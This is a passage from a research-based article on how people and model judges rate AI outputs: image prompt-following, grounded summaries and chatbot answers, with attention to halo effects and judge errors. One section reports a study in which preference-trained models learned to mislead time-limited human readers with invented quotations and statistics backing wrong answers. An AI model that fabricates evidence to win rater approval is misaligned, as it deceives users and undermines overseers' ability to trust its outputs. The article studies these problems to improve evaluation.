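| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with the first two templates and last with the third, while Imagen did the opposite. On the skill prompts, Muse came first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last with all three templates.

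Small differences in these averages don't mean much. When Wiles and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance, Stable Diffusion XL no longer had a lead on the existing prompts, and its results were similar to Muse's.

Much of the disagreement came from the prompts. Raters can't say with confidence whether an image shows "a futuristic sculpture", and "a bottle of Irn-Bru" requires them to know what the Scottish soft drink looks like. Wiles and colleagues therefore selected the prompts on which raters agreed fairly well, which left 725 of the skill prompts and 531 of the existing ones. On the selected skill prompts, all four templates ranked the generators in the same order. On the selected existing prompts, some conflicts remained, and the question-by-question template often disagreed with the others. The selection also removed vague requests, which people do make.

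Templates that gave similar results for generators still often gave different results for individual images. Even on the selected prompts, each of the other templates predicted the side-by-side choice for only about 70% of pairs. Preference data for training consist of individual pairs, so a team that replaced side-by-side choices with one of the other templates would change many of the labels.

Questions can also misrepresent the prompt. One prompt specified no cars, but the software generated a question about whether there were cars. Three images with full marks on the Likert and word-level templates scored only 0.5 on the questions. The raters may have answered every question correctly, since the error was in the questions themselves. Translation raters have the same problem when a reference translation contains a mistake.

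### Can software fill in the same scales?

Wu, Huang and Wei had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, rate pictures on prompt-following, beauty, "fidelity" and harmlessness, and briefly explain each score. Their dataset, VisionPrefer, contains 1.2 million preferences. A reward model trained on it predicted human choices about as well as models trained on human labels. Its average accuracy over three datasets was 70.5%, against 71.3% for the best of those models.

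One of their published examples shows that software can also fail to keep the scales separate. The prompt asked for a toy giraffe in a ballet skirt dancing by a river. GPT-4V's explanation for prompt-following was that the giraffe wasn't wearing a ballet skirt. Its explanation for "fidelity", which should have been about the shape of the animal, repeated this complaint and added that the giraffe wasn't dancing. Yet its explanation for harmlessness described the same giraffe as dancing in a ballet skirt. This is only one example from an older model, but it shows that four separate scores aren't necessarily independent.

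A newer automatic rater, ImageDoctor, predicts the four RichHF-18K grades and also marks the regions where an image has flaws or departs from the prompt. Its alignment results suggest that models have become much better at reproducing these human ratings. But the ratings and images both date from 2023, and Liang and colleagues estimated that only about 10% of the Pick-a-Pic images were free of visible flaws. Recent generators probably make fewer gross errors, so a rater trained on the old images could give nearly all new ones high marks and miss subtler faults.

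How good an automatic rater looks also depends on which human rating template it is compared with. On the existing prompts, Wiles and colleagues found that TIFA, a question-answering method, had a rank correlation of 0.34 with Likert grades, compared with 0.27 for PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP. But in side-by-side comparisons, PyramidCLIP matched people's choices 64.3% of the time and TIFA 41.7%.

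A video's match to its prompt seems harder to judge than an image's. Wiles and colleagues also had people rate clips from three video generators, using the Likert, word-level and side-by-side templates. Their best automatic method agreed with 55.8% of the side-by-side choices, compared with 72.2% and 78.8% for still images on the two sets of prompts. A video can match its prompt in one second and not in the next, so a single grade has to cover more than it does for a picture.

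### What if people simply want beautiful pictures?

Wu, Sun and colleagues favour overall choices because someone who asks for a picture usually wants it to look good. They write that human feedback can do far more than enforce an exact match if it also takes people's taste into account. The Discord users in their data wrote the prompts themselves and chose images for their own use, so their choices are arguably better evidence of what people want than any checklist. A generator trained only to satisfy the checklist could produce images that match their prompts but that people find unattractive.

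Sometimes the prompt itself asks for beauty. If it asks for "an elegant oil painting", a clumsy one doesn't match it. The rater has to consider beauty to judge the match, so no wording of the instructions will completely separate the two.

Separate scores are useful even if beauty matters as much as match, because a developer can decide later how much each should count, as with MQM's penalty points, and can choose different weights for different uses. If one image scores 5 for beauty and 2 for match and another scores 3 and 5, the first has the higher weighted average only when beauty's weight is above 0.6, as in the earlier example of preference labels. A developer might set that weight at 0.7 for a poster and at 0.2 for a diagram in a repair manual. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar use for their scores, letting people choose a generator that suits their own preferences. Separate scores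 also allow rules that no weighted average can express, such as rejecting every image with a match below 4 and then taking the most beautiful of the rest.

When raters make only an overall choice, they or the people who wrote their instructions have already made this decision, and a developer who receives only the finished labels can't undo it. The instruction about the horned cat may suit people who make wallpaper, but it would be a poor rule for medical illustrations.

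Developers can also lose this freedom after collecting separate scores. Wu, Huang and Wei averaged their four scores into one before training. Two of the four, beauty and "fidelity", are mainly about appearance, so appearance got about twice the weight of the match to the prompt. This ratio follows from the number of scales they had for each quality, and nothing in the paper suggests that they chose it because users wanted it.

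## What changes when raters of summaries and sourced answers see the document?

Summaries and sourced answers are forms of grounded generation, in which the output should say only what a given document supports. Suppose a chatbot summarises a drug trial in two sentences: "The tablets reduced headaches in most patients. The effect lasted about six weeks." The trial report supports the first sentence but doesn't say how long the effect lasted. A rater who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt the second sentence, because it is as fluent and plausible as the first. A rater who also has the report can check the six-week figure and see that it isn't there.

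A sentence can be true without being supported by the document. Another trial may have found that the effect lasts six weeks, but that doesn't make the sentence a faithful summary of this trial. Raters who know the subject therefore have to set their knowledge aside. *ragR* (2026), which presents software for assessing answers built from retrieved documents, told its two human annotators to judge support only by the displayed text and to go by the most literal evidence when in doubt.

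### Understanding first, support second

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, designed a protocol called AIS, short for Attributable to Identified Sources. It has two steps:

1. The rater reads the output and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and answers whether all of the information is clear enough to understand.
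2. If it is, the source appears, and the rater answers whether it fully supports all of the information.

In the second step, raters put "according to the news article" in front of the output and decide whether the result is accurate. They answer "no" if even one detail is unsupported. Five raters judged each output, and the researchers used the majority answer.

Hiding the source in the first step makes raters stricter. For example, a summary may say "he resigned" without saying who "he" is. A rater who has just read the article knows, and may not notice the omission. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, so AIS raters judge clarity without the source and fidelity with it.

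The second step can take some work. In one of their examples, a system's output gives George Harrison's age as 25 when his first solo album came out. The source says only that he was born in February 1943 and that the album was released in November 1968, so the rater has to calculate his age.

The researchers tried the protocol on several versions of a small question-answering model. Some versions received a passage containing the answer, and one had to answer without it:

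| Version of the model | Understandable | Supported, among understandable answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the passage, no training on the task | 43.0% | 82.6% | 36% |
| Trained on the task, no passage | 57.8% | 25.2% | 15% |
| Trained on the task, given the passage | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87% |

The last column multiplies the other two to account for answers that failed the first step, which the support score leaves out. The untrained version scores nearly as high on support as the best one, but fewer than half of its answers made enough sense to check.

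On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, raters found full support for 99.4% of the understandable summaries by a system that copies sentences from the article, 87.2% of those by a system that writes its own, and only 54.1% of those written by humans, which came from the highlights published with the articles. Perhaps the journalists drew on things they knew but had left out of the article. A rater who compared a system's output with one of these human summaries instead of the article would often be checking it against claims that the article doesn't support.

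Raters agreed fairly well on support, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.79 depending on the task. They agreed less on whether a news summary was understandable (0.46). On 50 of these summaries, they agreed with two of the researchers no better than chance about which were understandable, but agreement on support was 0.61.

When raters and researchers disagreed, the raters were usually more lenient. In one case, the answer named John Mayer as the founder of a charity fund, but the matching sentence in the document gave only the surname. Raters accepted the document as support, and the researchers did not. Assuming that the surname referred to the famous singer is forgivable, but by making the same kind of assumption, raters could accept an answer that confuses two people with the same surname.

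*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) reused the two questions with three raters per answer. An answer counted as supported only if at least two raters said it was. If one rater flagged the example as corrupted and the other two disagreed with each other, the answer counted as unsupported, which is a sensible default when the aim is to catch invented claims.

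### Separate ratings for summaries, one label for training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Their raters also read the summaries first, and wrote down what they thought each one meant before seeing the post. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

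Having raters write down their interpretation of a summary before they read the post exposes ambiguities that the post would resolve. One human-written summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". A reader might picture someone newly single, or a couple who haven't been out for years. The post explains that the writer once had a girlfriend for three years but has never been on an actual date. A rater who had read the post first would probably find the summary clear enough.

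The comparisons trained the reward model. In a separate exercise, raters graded summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales:

- coherence, which is how easy the summary is to understand when read on its own
- accuracy, which is whether its statements match the post
- coverage, which is how much of the important information it includes
- overall quality, which is how well it represents the post

Coherence is a form of cleanliness, while accuracy and coverage are forms of fidelity. The six-week claim about the tablets would lower accuracy, and leaving out a serious side effect would lower coverage even if every remaining sentence were accurate.

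On the accuracy scale, a summary that adds anything the post doesn't mention, however small, can score no more than 5, and a substantial addition lowers the score to 4. This makes averages easy to misread. If half of a system's summaries score 7 and the other half score 5 because each contains a small invention, the average is 6, which looks good even though half the summaries contain inventions.

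The instructions for the comparisons listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, and in general gave more weight to those nearer the top. Clarity therefore came before accuracy, although "essence", the first item, also concerns how well the summary represents the post. Raters had no firm rules for trading one quality against another and were expected to learn the balance through practice and feedback. Each training label thus mixed cleanliness with fidelity, even though raters could see the post.

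Raters preferred the larger trained model's summaries to human-written ones, and still did so about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. On each separate scale, the trained models beat models that had only imitated human summaries, with the largest gain in coverage.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used similar criteria to compare summaries of book passages. Under its guidelines, raters had to judge coherence "ignoring the passage". Ignoring a passage they have read is harder than judging a summary without having seen the passage, since people can't easily forget who the characters are.

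### When a faithful answer doesn't help

An answer can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark from Google, checks for such answers. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, collected 1,719 prompts, each with a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. One request was for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. An answer that wind energy is renewable and clean "but has some challenges too" is faithful to the report but of little use.

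The score depends on whether the answer deals adequately with the request and whether the document supports every claim that needs support. An answer must pass both tests.

The raters are language models. For the first question, the researchers gave them the request and the answer, with and without the document. All three models matched human labels better without it on the measure used to choose the prompts, so the benchmark leaves the document out at this step. Based on the published error rates, the models seem to have failed to flag 63% to 81% of the inadequate answers without the document and 74% to 92% with it. If so, seeing the document made the models more lenient, much as Rashkin and colleagues had found with people.

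The check is lenient because an answer fails only if all three judges reject it. It lowered scores by 1% to 5%, enough to swap the first two places in the original ranking.

The judges also miss many unsupported claims. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced two newer judges and tested them on 320 answers that people had already labelled. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these counts:

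| Judge | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Gemini and GPT-5 both had the whole document, but one accepted about half of the unsupported answers and the other rejected more than a quarter of the supported ones. Gemini was right 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. Calling every answer supported would have been right 79% of the time, but would have caught none of the unsupported answers. Newer models may well do better.

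Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in a benchmark. Based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, 77% of these answers would count as supported, close to the true 79%, even though 77 verdicts were wrong. Errors don't cancel in the same way in preference data, where a wrong verdict on one answer can reverse the label for that pair.

### The same summaries under four protocols

Does the document actually change people's ratings? Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, rated summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems under four protocols:

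- With the document hidden, raters said which summaries they liked, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- With the document visible, they used the same scale to rate how well each summary covered the important information.
- With a human-written reference summary, they rated how similar the content was.
- With atomic facts, they checked which individual facts from the reference summary also appeared in the system's summary.

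Liu and colleagues call the second protocol "reference-free" because it has no reference summary, although the raters did have the source document.

For the fourth protocol, the researchers themselves broke each reference summary into short facts. If it contains four facts and the system's summary includes three, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. They then reduced the score of any summary longer than the reference. The table gives the correlations between the average scores of the 12 systems, with this length penalty applied to the atomic facts:

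| | Document hidden | Document visible | Reference summary | Atomic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document hidden | – | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Document visible | 0.93 | – | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Reference summary | −0.06 | −0.25 | – | 0.76 |
| Summary length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

Raters who could check coverage against the article gave the systems almost the same relative scores as raters who had nothing to check against.

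Summary length may explain part of the correlation between the two protocols. Longer summaries usually cover more, so raters with the document had good reason to favour them, and raters without it may have liked the extra detail. But the correlation is still about 0.74 when we control for length, though this figure is rough because it comes from 12 systems.

Individual raters show a similar pattern. In a small follow-up with four people who had each annotated around 20 examples, a rater's scores with the document correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.404) than with other people's scores with the document (0.188). This looks like a fairly strong halo effect, in which raters' own taste influences their scores even when they have the document.

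Liu and colleagues also compared four models, including GPT-3, which had no special training on these news summaries:

| | Document hidden | Document visible | Reference summary | Atomic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| Human summary | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

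GPT-3 came first under the first two protocols and last under the other two. Length can't explain its lead over BART, because their summaries averaged the same number of words. BART and BRIO had trained on this kind of summary, which probably helped them resemble the reference. Raters liked the human-written reference summaries least, whether or not they saw the article.

The experiment shows that a rater with the document can give much the same scores as a rater without it. This finding can't be generalized to all fidelity ratings, because the raters with the document judged whether a summary included the important points, which is partly a matter of taste. They weren't asked to look for unsupported claims. A narrow question about support, like the one in AIS, might have produced quite different results.

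### Three minutes with a long passage

A Reddit post takes a minute or so to read. Many documents take far longer, and raters with a deadline will skim them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers a passage, a question, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, so finishing one in that time would have meant reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

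The researchers compared a model's answers before and after preference training. They tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments for this kind of question and one on general chatbot preferences:

| Reward model | Wrong answers approved, before | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
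| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but readers approved its answers more often. With the first reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though they had the passage in front of them and earned twice as much for a correct verdict.

Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, so laziness doesn't seem to be the reason. But the model's arguments had changed. Before training, it often contradicted itself, for example by arguing for one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader agreed because of the figures.

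When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of human approval, it misled readers far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore seems to come at least partly from what the human labels reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment had no group without the passage and no group with unlimited time, so we can't tell how much the text helped readers or how much the time limit hurt them. The model was also small by current standards. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that showing raters the source doesn't guarantee that they check claims against it. A rater who had the document on screen but read only a fifth of it may have judged the claim that matters without seeing the relevant text.

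### Do smaller questions and highlights help?

One way to make a long document manageable is to split the output into claims and check each one. Jacovi and colleagues tried this with their model judges. They compared a prompt that asks for one verdict on the whole answer with a prompt that asks for a verdict on each sentence, with an excerpt from the document as evidence. A stricter version also told the judge to accept only indisputable support. Each cell gives the share of unsupported answers that the judge accepted, followed in brackets by the share of supported answers that it rejected:

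| Judge | One verdict | Sentence by sentence | Sentence by sentence, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% (7%) | 47% (31%) | 34% (35%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% (4%) | 69% (4%) | 56% (5%) |
| GPT-4o | 94% (1%) | 53% (12%) | 32% (17%) |

When asked for one verdict on the whole answer, Gemini and GPT-4o accepted nearly everything. Judging each sentence separately caught many more errors, with almost no downside for Gemini but a considerable one for Claude. The prompts also differed in other ways, and only 62 answers were unsupported, but all three judges caught more errors when they went sentence by sentence.

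These are models, and people may respond differently, but the human evidence is less direct. In the test by Liu and colleagues, agreement (alpha) was about 0.75 among raters who checked atomic facts and between 0.22 and 0.35 among those who graded whole summaries from 1 to 5. Raters should agree more easily on whether a fact is present, so the higher alpha doesn't prove that those who checked facts were more often right.

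Splitting an answer into sentences doesn't help if the labels are confusing. *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual test set of answers based on retrieved documents, first asked three annotators to label each sentence as "supported" or as one of several kinds of error, such as a contradiction or a shift in nuance. Agreement was very low, and using fewer categories didn't raise it enough. It then had annotators choose between "supported", "not supported" and "challenging to determine" before going into detail, and gave them a flow chart to follow. Annotators rated relevance separately, with options ranging from directly answering the question to being unrelated to it.

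Checking claims separately can also miss errors in what they imply together. Suppose an article reports that a company dismissed its director and then lost money. A summary says, "The company lost money. It dismissed its director." The article supports each sentence, but most readers will assume that the losses led to the dismissal. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge the whole summary for this reason.

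The errors raters can find also depend on where they start. Raters who look for each of the output's claims in the document can find invented claims but not omissions. To find omissions, raters can take facts from a reference summary and look for them in the output, as Liu and colleagues' raters did. This check misses invented claims, so a protocol meant to catch both kinds of error needs both checks.

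Highlighting the relevant part of the document might save raters time, but it works better for some claims than for others. If the trial report states that the effect lasted four weeks, a rater who sees that sentence highlighted will spot the error at once. If the report never says how long the effect lasted, there is no relevant sentence to highlight. Software that always highlights something would pick the nearest match, perhaps a statement that the trial ran for six weeks, and a hurried rater could easily mistake it for support.

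Quotations can mislead raters when the system under test chooses them, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A text search would expose the quotations that the trained model invented, but not the real ones it picked because they supported the wrong answer. Even an aid that nobody has slanted can mislead people, just as some professionals kept the false error marks that Riley and colleagues had planted in translations.

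None of these experiments gave some human raters highlights and others the plain document, so they don't show how much highlighting helps or how often it misleads. A useful test would include some claims with deliberately misleading highlights and count how many raters accept those claims. It should also compare highlights picked by the system under test with those picked by someone else.

When a system answers from retrieved documents, the rater usually sees only the passages it found, not everything it searched. If the system missed a later report that withdrew a trial's findings, the passages can still fully support an answer based on those findings. In *ragR*, annotators judged separately whether each retrieved passage was useful and whether the passages supported a reference answer, which helps to distinguish a bad search from a bad answer. They were also told not to assume that a passage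 was useful because it ranked high in the results.

### What could the raters of recent preference data see?

Most of the protocols above measure how good a system is, but preference data are used to train systems to give grounded answers. In several recent examples of such data, no person compared two answers with the document in front of them.

*Enhancing RAG with Active Learning on Conversation Records* (2025) uses human labels but not human comparisons, because users of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which write answers from retrieved documents, normally get only one answer. Annotators instead decide whether the answer contains a hallucination. If it doesn't, the researchers record it as preferred to an explicit refusal to answer, and if it does, they record the refusal as preferred. The description of this step doesn't specify whether annotators had the retrieved documents.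 This is the most important detail of the step, because an annotator without the documents could miss the invented six weeks, and the resulting label would train the model to invent durations instead of declining to answer.

Even if every label of this kind were correct, a model trained on them would learn only when to refuse, because they include no pair in which a well-supported answer is preferred to a poorly supported one.

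*RPO* (2025) chooses its pairs of answers without human raters. The researchers have a model answer each question twice, with and without retrieved documents, and compare both answers with the known correct one. They prefer the answer that used the documents if the documents helped, and the answer from memory if the documents misled the model. Pairs of the second kind reward truth over fidelity to the documents. That is reasonable for a general question-answering system, but a lawyer would want the opposite from a summary of a contract.

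For summaries, some researchers have replaced human raters with language models that receive the source. The prompt in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) contains the post, two summaries, and definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality that closely follow those of Stiennon and colleagues. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions in a prompt that contains the post and one summary. The performance of the FACTS judges suggests that a model may still miss a good deal even when it has the document.

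The closest thing to a test of what raters gain from more evidence comes from general chatbot data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on labels from three set-ups:

1. Annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies.
2. They also received notes written by a language model, for example on how objective the question was and which qualities to look for.
3. They followed the full protocol, which also let them use search engines and other language models.

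The same annotators worked in all three set-ups, on different but similar sets of conversations. All three set-ups improved the reward model, with reported gains of 3.2 points for the full protocol, 1.1 points for the notes, and less than 1.1 points for the conversation alone. Before the experiment, the researchers checked that the three sets of data gave results within 0.6 points of each other, so the advantage of the full protocol is probably real.

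However, it doesn't isolate the effect of a source document, because annotators with a search engine choose their own evidence, and another language model can give them opinions as well as facts. Part of the gain may come from those opinions.

A limited search, which did not specifically target this question, found no controlled comparison of preference labels made with and without the source. In a fairly simple experiment, two groups of raters would choose between the same pairs of answers, one group with the document and one without, and specialists with plenty of time would decide which answers the document supports. In some pairs, the more polished answer would contain an unsupported claim. A third group with the document and a three-minute limit would show how much of any benefit remains when raters have to skim.

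## Do separate scales for chatbot answers measure separate things?

Raters often have no reference document to check a chatbot's answer against. Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell and gets a polished paragraph that gives the year as 1991. The rater can see from the prompt that the paragraph answers the question, but nothing on the screen shows that the wall fell in 1989, so the rater has to know the date or look it up.

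Chatbot answers are the hardest case for protocols borrowed from speech and translation because raters have no shared reference. MQM raters who disagree about a translation can go back to the same source text, but raters of a chatbot answer each rely on their own memory or find their own web page, so their correctness scores depend partly on what they know. Because the topic changes from prompt to prompt, a rater who knows a lot about one may be guessing about the next.

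*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that people are bad at telling correct chatbot answers from incorrect ones. Participants rated answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. For accuracy, they gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their ratings of whether an answer contained enough information to judge its accuracy were also close, averaging 3.45 for correct answers and 3.38 for incorrect ones.

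### What overall scores leave out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the most detailed human experiment on this problem, though its models are now several generations old. The researchers collected summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, along with human-written versions. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, changes to information in the request, repetition, or refusal to answer.

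The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes and changes to information in the request also lowered it, but by much less. Four other kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, which was too rare for a proper test.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single overall score under-represents factual accuracy. But the regression can't show whether the people giving overall scores missed the factual mistakes or noticed them and didn't mind. They seem more likely to have missed them, because only the other group had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. If so, a separate correctness score wouldn't help by itself, because raters would miss the same mistakes.

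### An assertive tone hides mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. One instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Since the instruction might also change how many mistakes the model really made, the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

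| Tone of the answers | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive answers had the fewest factual errors, but the researchers found the most in them. Among answers in which the researchers found a factual error, the crowd flagged about one in ten of the assertive ones and nearly six in ten of the cautious ones.

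The researchers' column comes from a small sample. Its percentages fit 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so it's weak evidence that an assertive tone makes a model less accurate. Cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The table shows fairly well that the crowd's error counts fell as the tone became more assertive, with no matching fall in the researchers' counts. The researchers weren't ideal judges, since they knew what the experiment was about and could presumably recognise the tone.

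Missing knowledge can't be the only reason crowd workers overlooked errors, because they also missed changes to information in the request, which they could have checked against the text on their screen. They flagged this error in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers flagged it in 19.3%. Complicated language, which the researchers varied in the same way, had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowd workers flagged.

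Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, even though different people gave the two scores. People may like an assertive tone, or better answers may tend to be more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the test that had gone through full reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. Because the models also differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness.

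A limited search found no direct replication with newer models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) studies a related problem using GPT-4o and other models, and finds that people across languages rely too heavily on answers that express too much certainty.

### Five scales for each answer

The chip maker Nvidia has published several sets of ratings for training chatbots. For the original set, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 people rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five scales:

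- helpfulness, which is the overall quality of the answer
- correctness, which covers both factual accuracy and completeness
- coherence, which is how clear and consistent the answer is
- complexity, from basic language to an expert's vocabulary
- verbosity, from terse to long-winded

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the scales but recruited about 1,000 people and had at least three of them, rather than one, rate each answer. They left out prompts that required programming because the annotators didn't have the expertise. Annotators could mark themselves as unsure of a correctness score if they couldn't verify key information.

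The guidelines show annotators that a clear answer can be false. In one example, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the answer attributes the condition to a tainted body and soul. It scores 3 out of 4 for coherence, 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness.

In practice, some of the scales moved together much more than others. These are their correlations with helpfulness:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
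|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness and the two scales carry almost the same information. WMT's adequacy and fluency scales correlated nearly as strongly, but those correlations compared average scores for whole systems, whereas the chatbot correlations compare scores for single answers.

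Wang and colleagues attribute the change between the two datasets to better models. Nearly all the answers in HelpSteer2 were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so in their view facts mattered more in deciding which answers were helpful. They may well be right, but using three or more raters also averages out random errors, which would raise the correlation between helpfulness and correctness even if people's priorities had not changed.

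The lower correlation for coherence doesn't prove that raters kept it separate from helpfulness. Almost every answer got a 3 or a 4 for coherence, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Raters also agreed less about coherence (kappa 0.43, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness), and random disagreement lowers correlations. The near-zero correlations for complexity and verbosity are not strong evidence against a halo effect either, because a high score on those scales isn't praise and a rater who liked an answer had no obvious reason to give it one.

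### What can a correlation of 0.94 mean?

A halo effect would produce a high correlation between helpfulness and correctness, but so would several other things. An answer with the wrong date is less helpful to someone who wants the date. The definitions also overlap, since an answer that omits something the user asked for loses points for correctness as well as helpfulness. And a rater who doesn't know when the wall fell may give the 1991 answer full marks on both scales. In that case, not knowing one fact has caused two separate errors, which isn't a halo effect.

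The agreement figures show that real differences between answers can't explain everything. Suppose we treat the kappa of 0.79 as the reliability of one rater's score, on both scales. The average of three raters then has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If errors on the two scales were unrelated, the correlation between the scales could not exceed 0.92, even if the most correct answers were always the most helpful. The observed correlation is 0.94. The calculation is rough and the margin is thin, but the kappa is probably too high, which would make the 0.92 limit too high as well, because the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and removed the answers with the largest disagreements. So at least some of the raters' errors seem to have affected both scales. These errors could have come from a halo effect, a missing fact, or a rater's personal reading of the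 overlapping definitions.

Narrower questions would remove the overlap. HelpSteer2's annotators also ticked a box if an answer contained incorrect information and another if key information was missing. Comparing helpfulness scores with the first box alone would better show how much raters cared about false statements.

### Fewer questions and better-informed raters

Later Nvidia datasets moved back towards a single judgement. After rating both answers to a prompt, HelpSteer2's annotators had also said which was better and by how much, from "slightly" to "much". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published these preferences, which correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. However, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The comparison therefore picked up differences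 that were too small for a five-point scale.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped the five scales for their 40,476 pairs of answers. Instead, annotators chose the better answer and explained why in a sentence or two. The researchers set higher requirements for annotators on specialist topics, such as a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. They also encouraged annotators to check claims on the web and barred them from using language models.

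HelpSteer3-Preference asked raters fewer questions than HelpSteer2 but gave them more resources. An expert with a search engine is more likely to catch a false claim, but an overall preference label doesn't show how much that claim affected the choice. For programming answers, annotators also considered whether the code had enough comments and followed the usual style, and only their written explanations may show whether these factors decided the choice.

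### Change one quality and keep the other

The most direct test for a halo effect uses answers that differ in only one quality, much as P.835's reference conditions vary noise and speech damage independently. An experimenter could write the answer about the Berlin Wall in four versions:

| | Correct year | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| **Polished** | 1989, in a smooth paragraph | 1991, in the same paragraph |
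| **Clumsy** | 1989, in awkward sentences | 1991, in the same awkward sentences |

If raters give the polished version a higher correctness score than the clumsy one with the same year, the difference measures how much polish affects that score. Repeating the test with the correct year on the screen would help explain the effect. Raters who don't know the year might reasonably take good writing as a sign of a competent author, but they should stop relying on that guess once they can see the year. Any remaining difference would be a halo effect that better evidence can't remove.

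Hosking and colleagues took some real answers to one prompt and showed them to raters with a different prompt. This mismatch should lower the scores for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters did mark the mismatched answers as less relevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. They didn't mark them worse for repetition, refusal or formatting.

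This looks like a halo effect, and Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then looked for reasons to support it. Some raters may instead have misunderstood the rating question and marked an answer "incorrect" because it didn't answer the prompt. That explanation is less plausible for self-contradiction, which doesn't depend on the prompt. The test with assertive and cautious answers is harder to interpret, because each instruction produced a new answer with its own facts.

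### Use different raters, or change the order

If one group rates correctness and another rates helpfulness, nobody's first score can influence their second. A developer could compare the correlation between the scales when the same people rate both and when different people rate each. The drop in correlation would show how much of it came from individual raters. That drop would include the effects of raters' own knowledge gaps and interpretations, so it would not isolate any halo effect.

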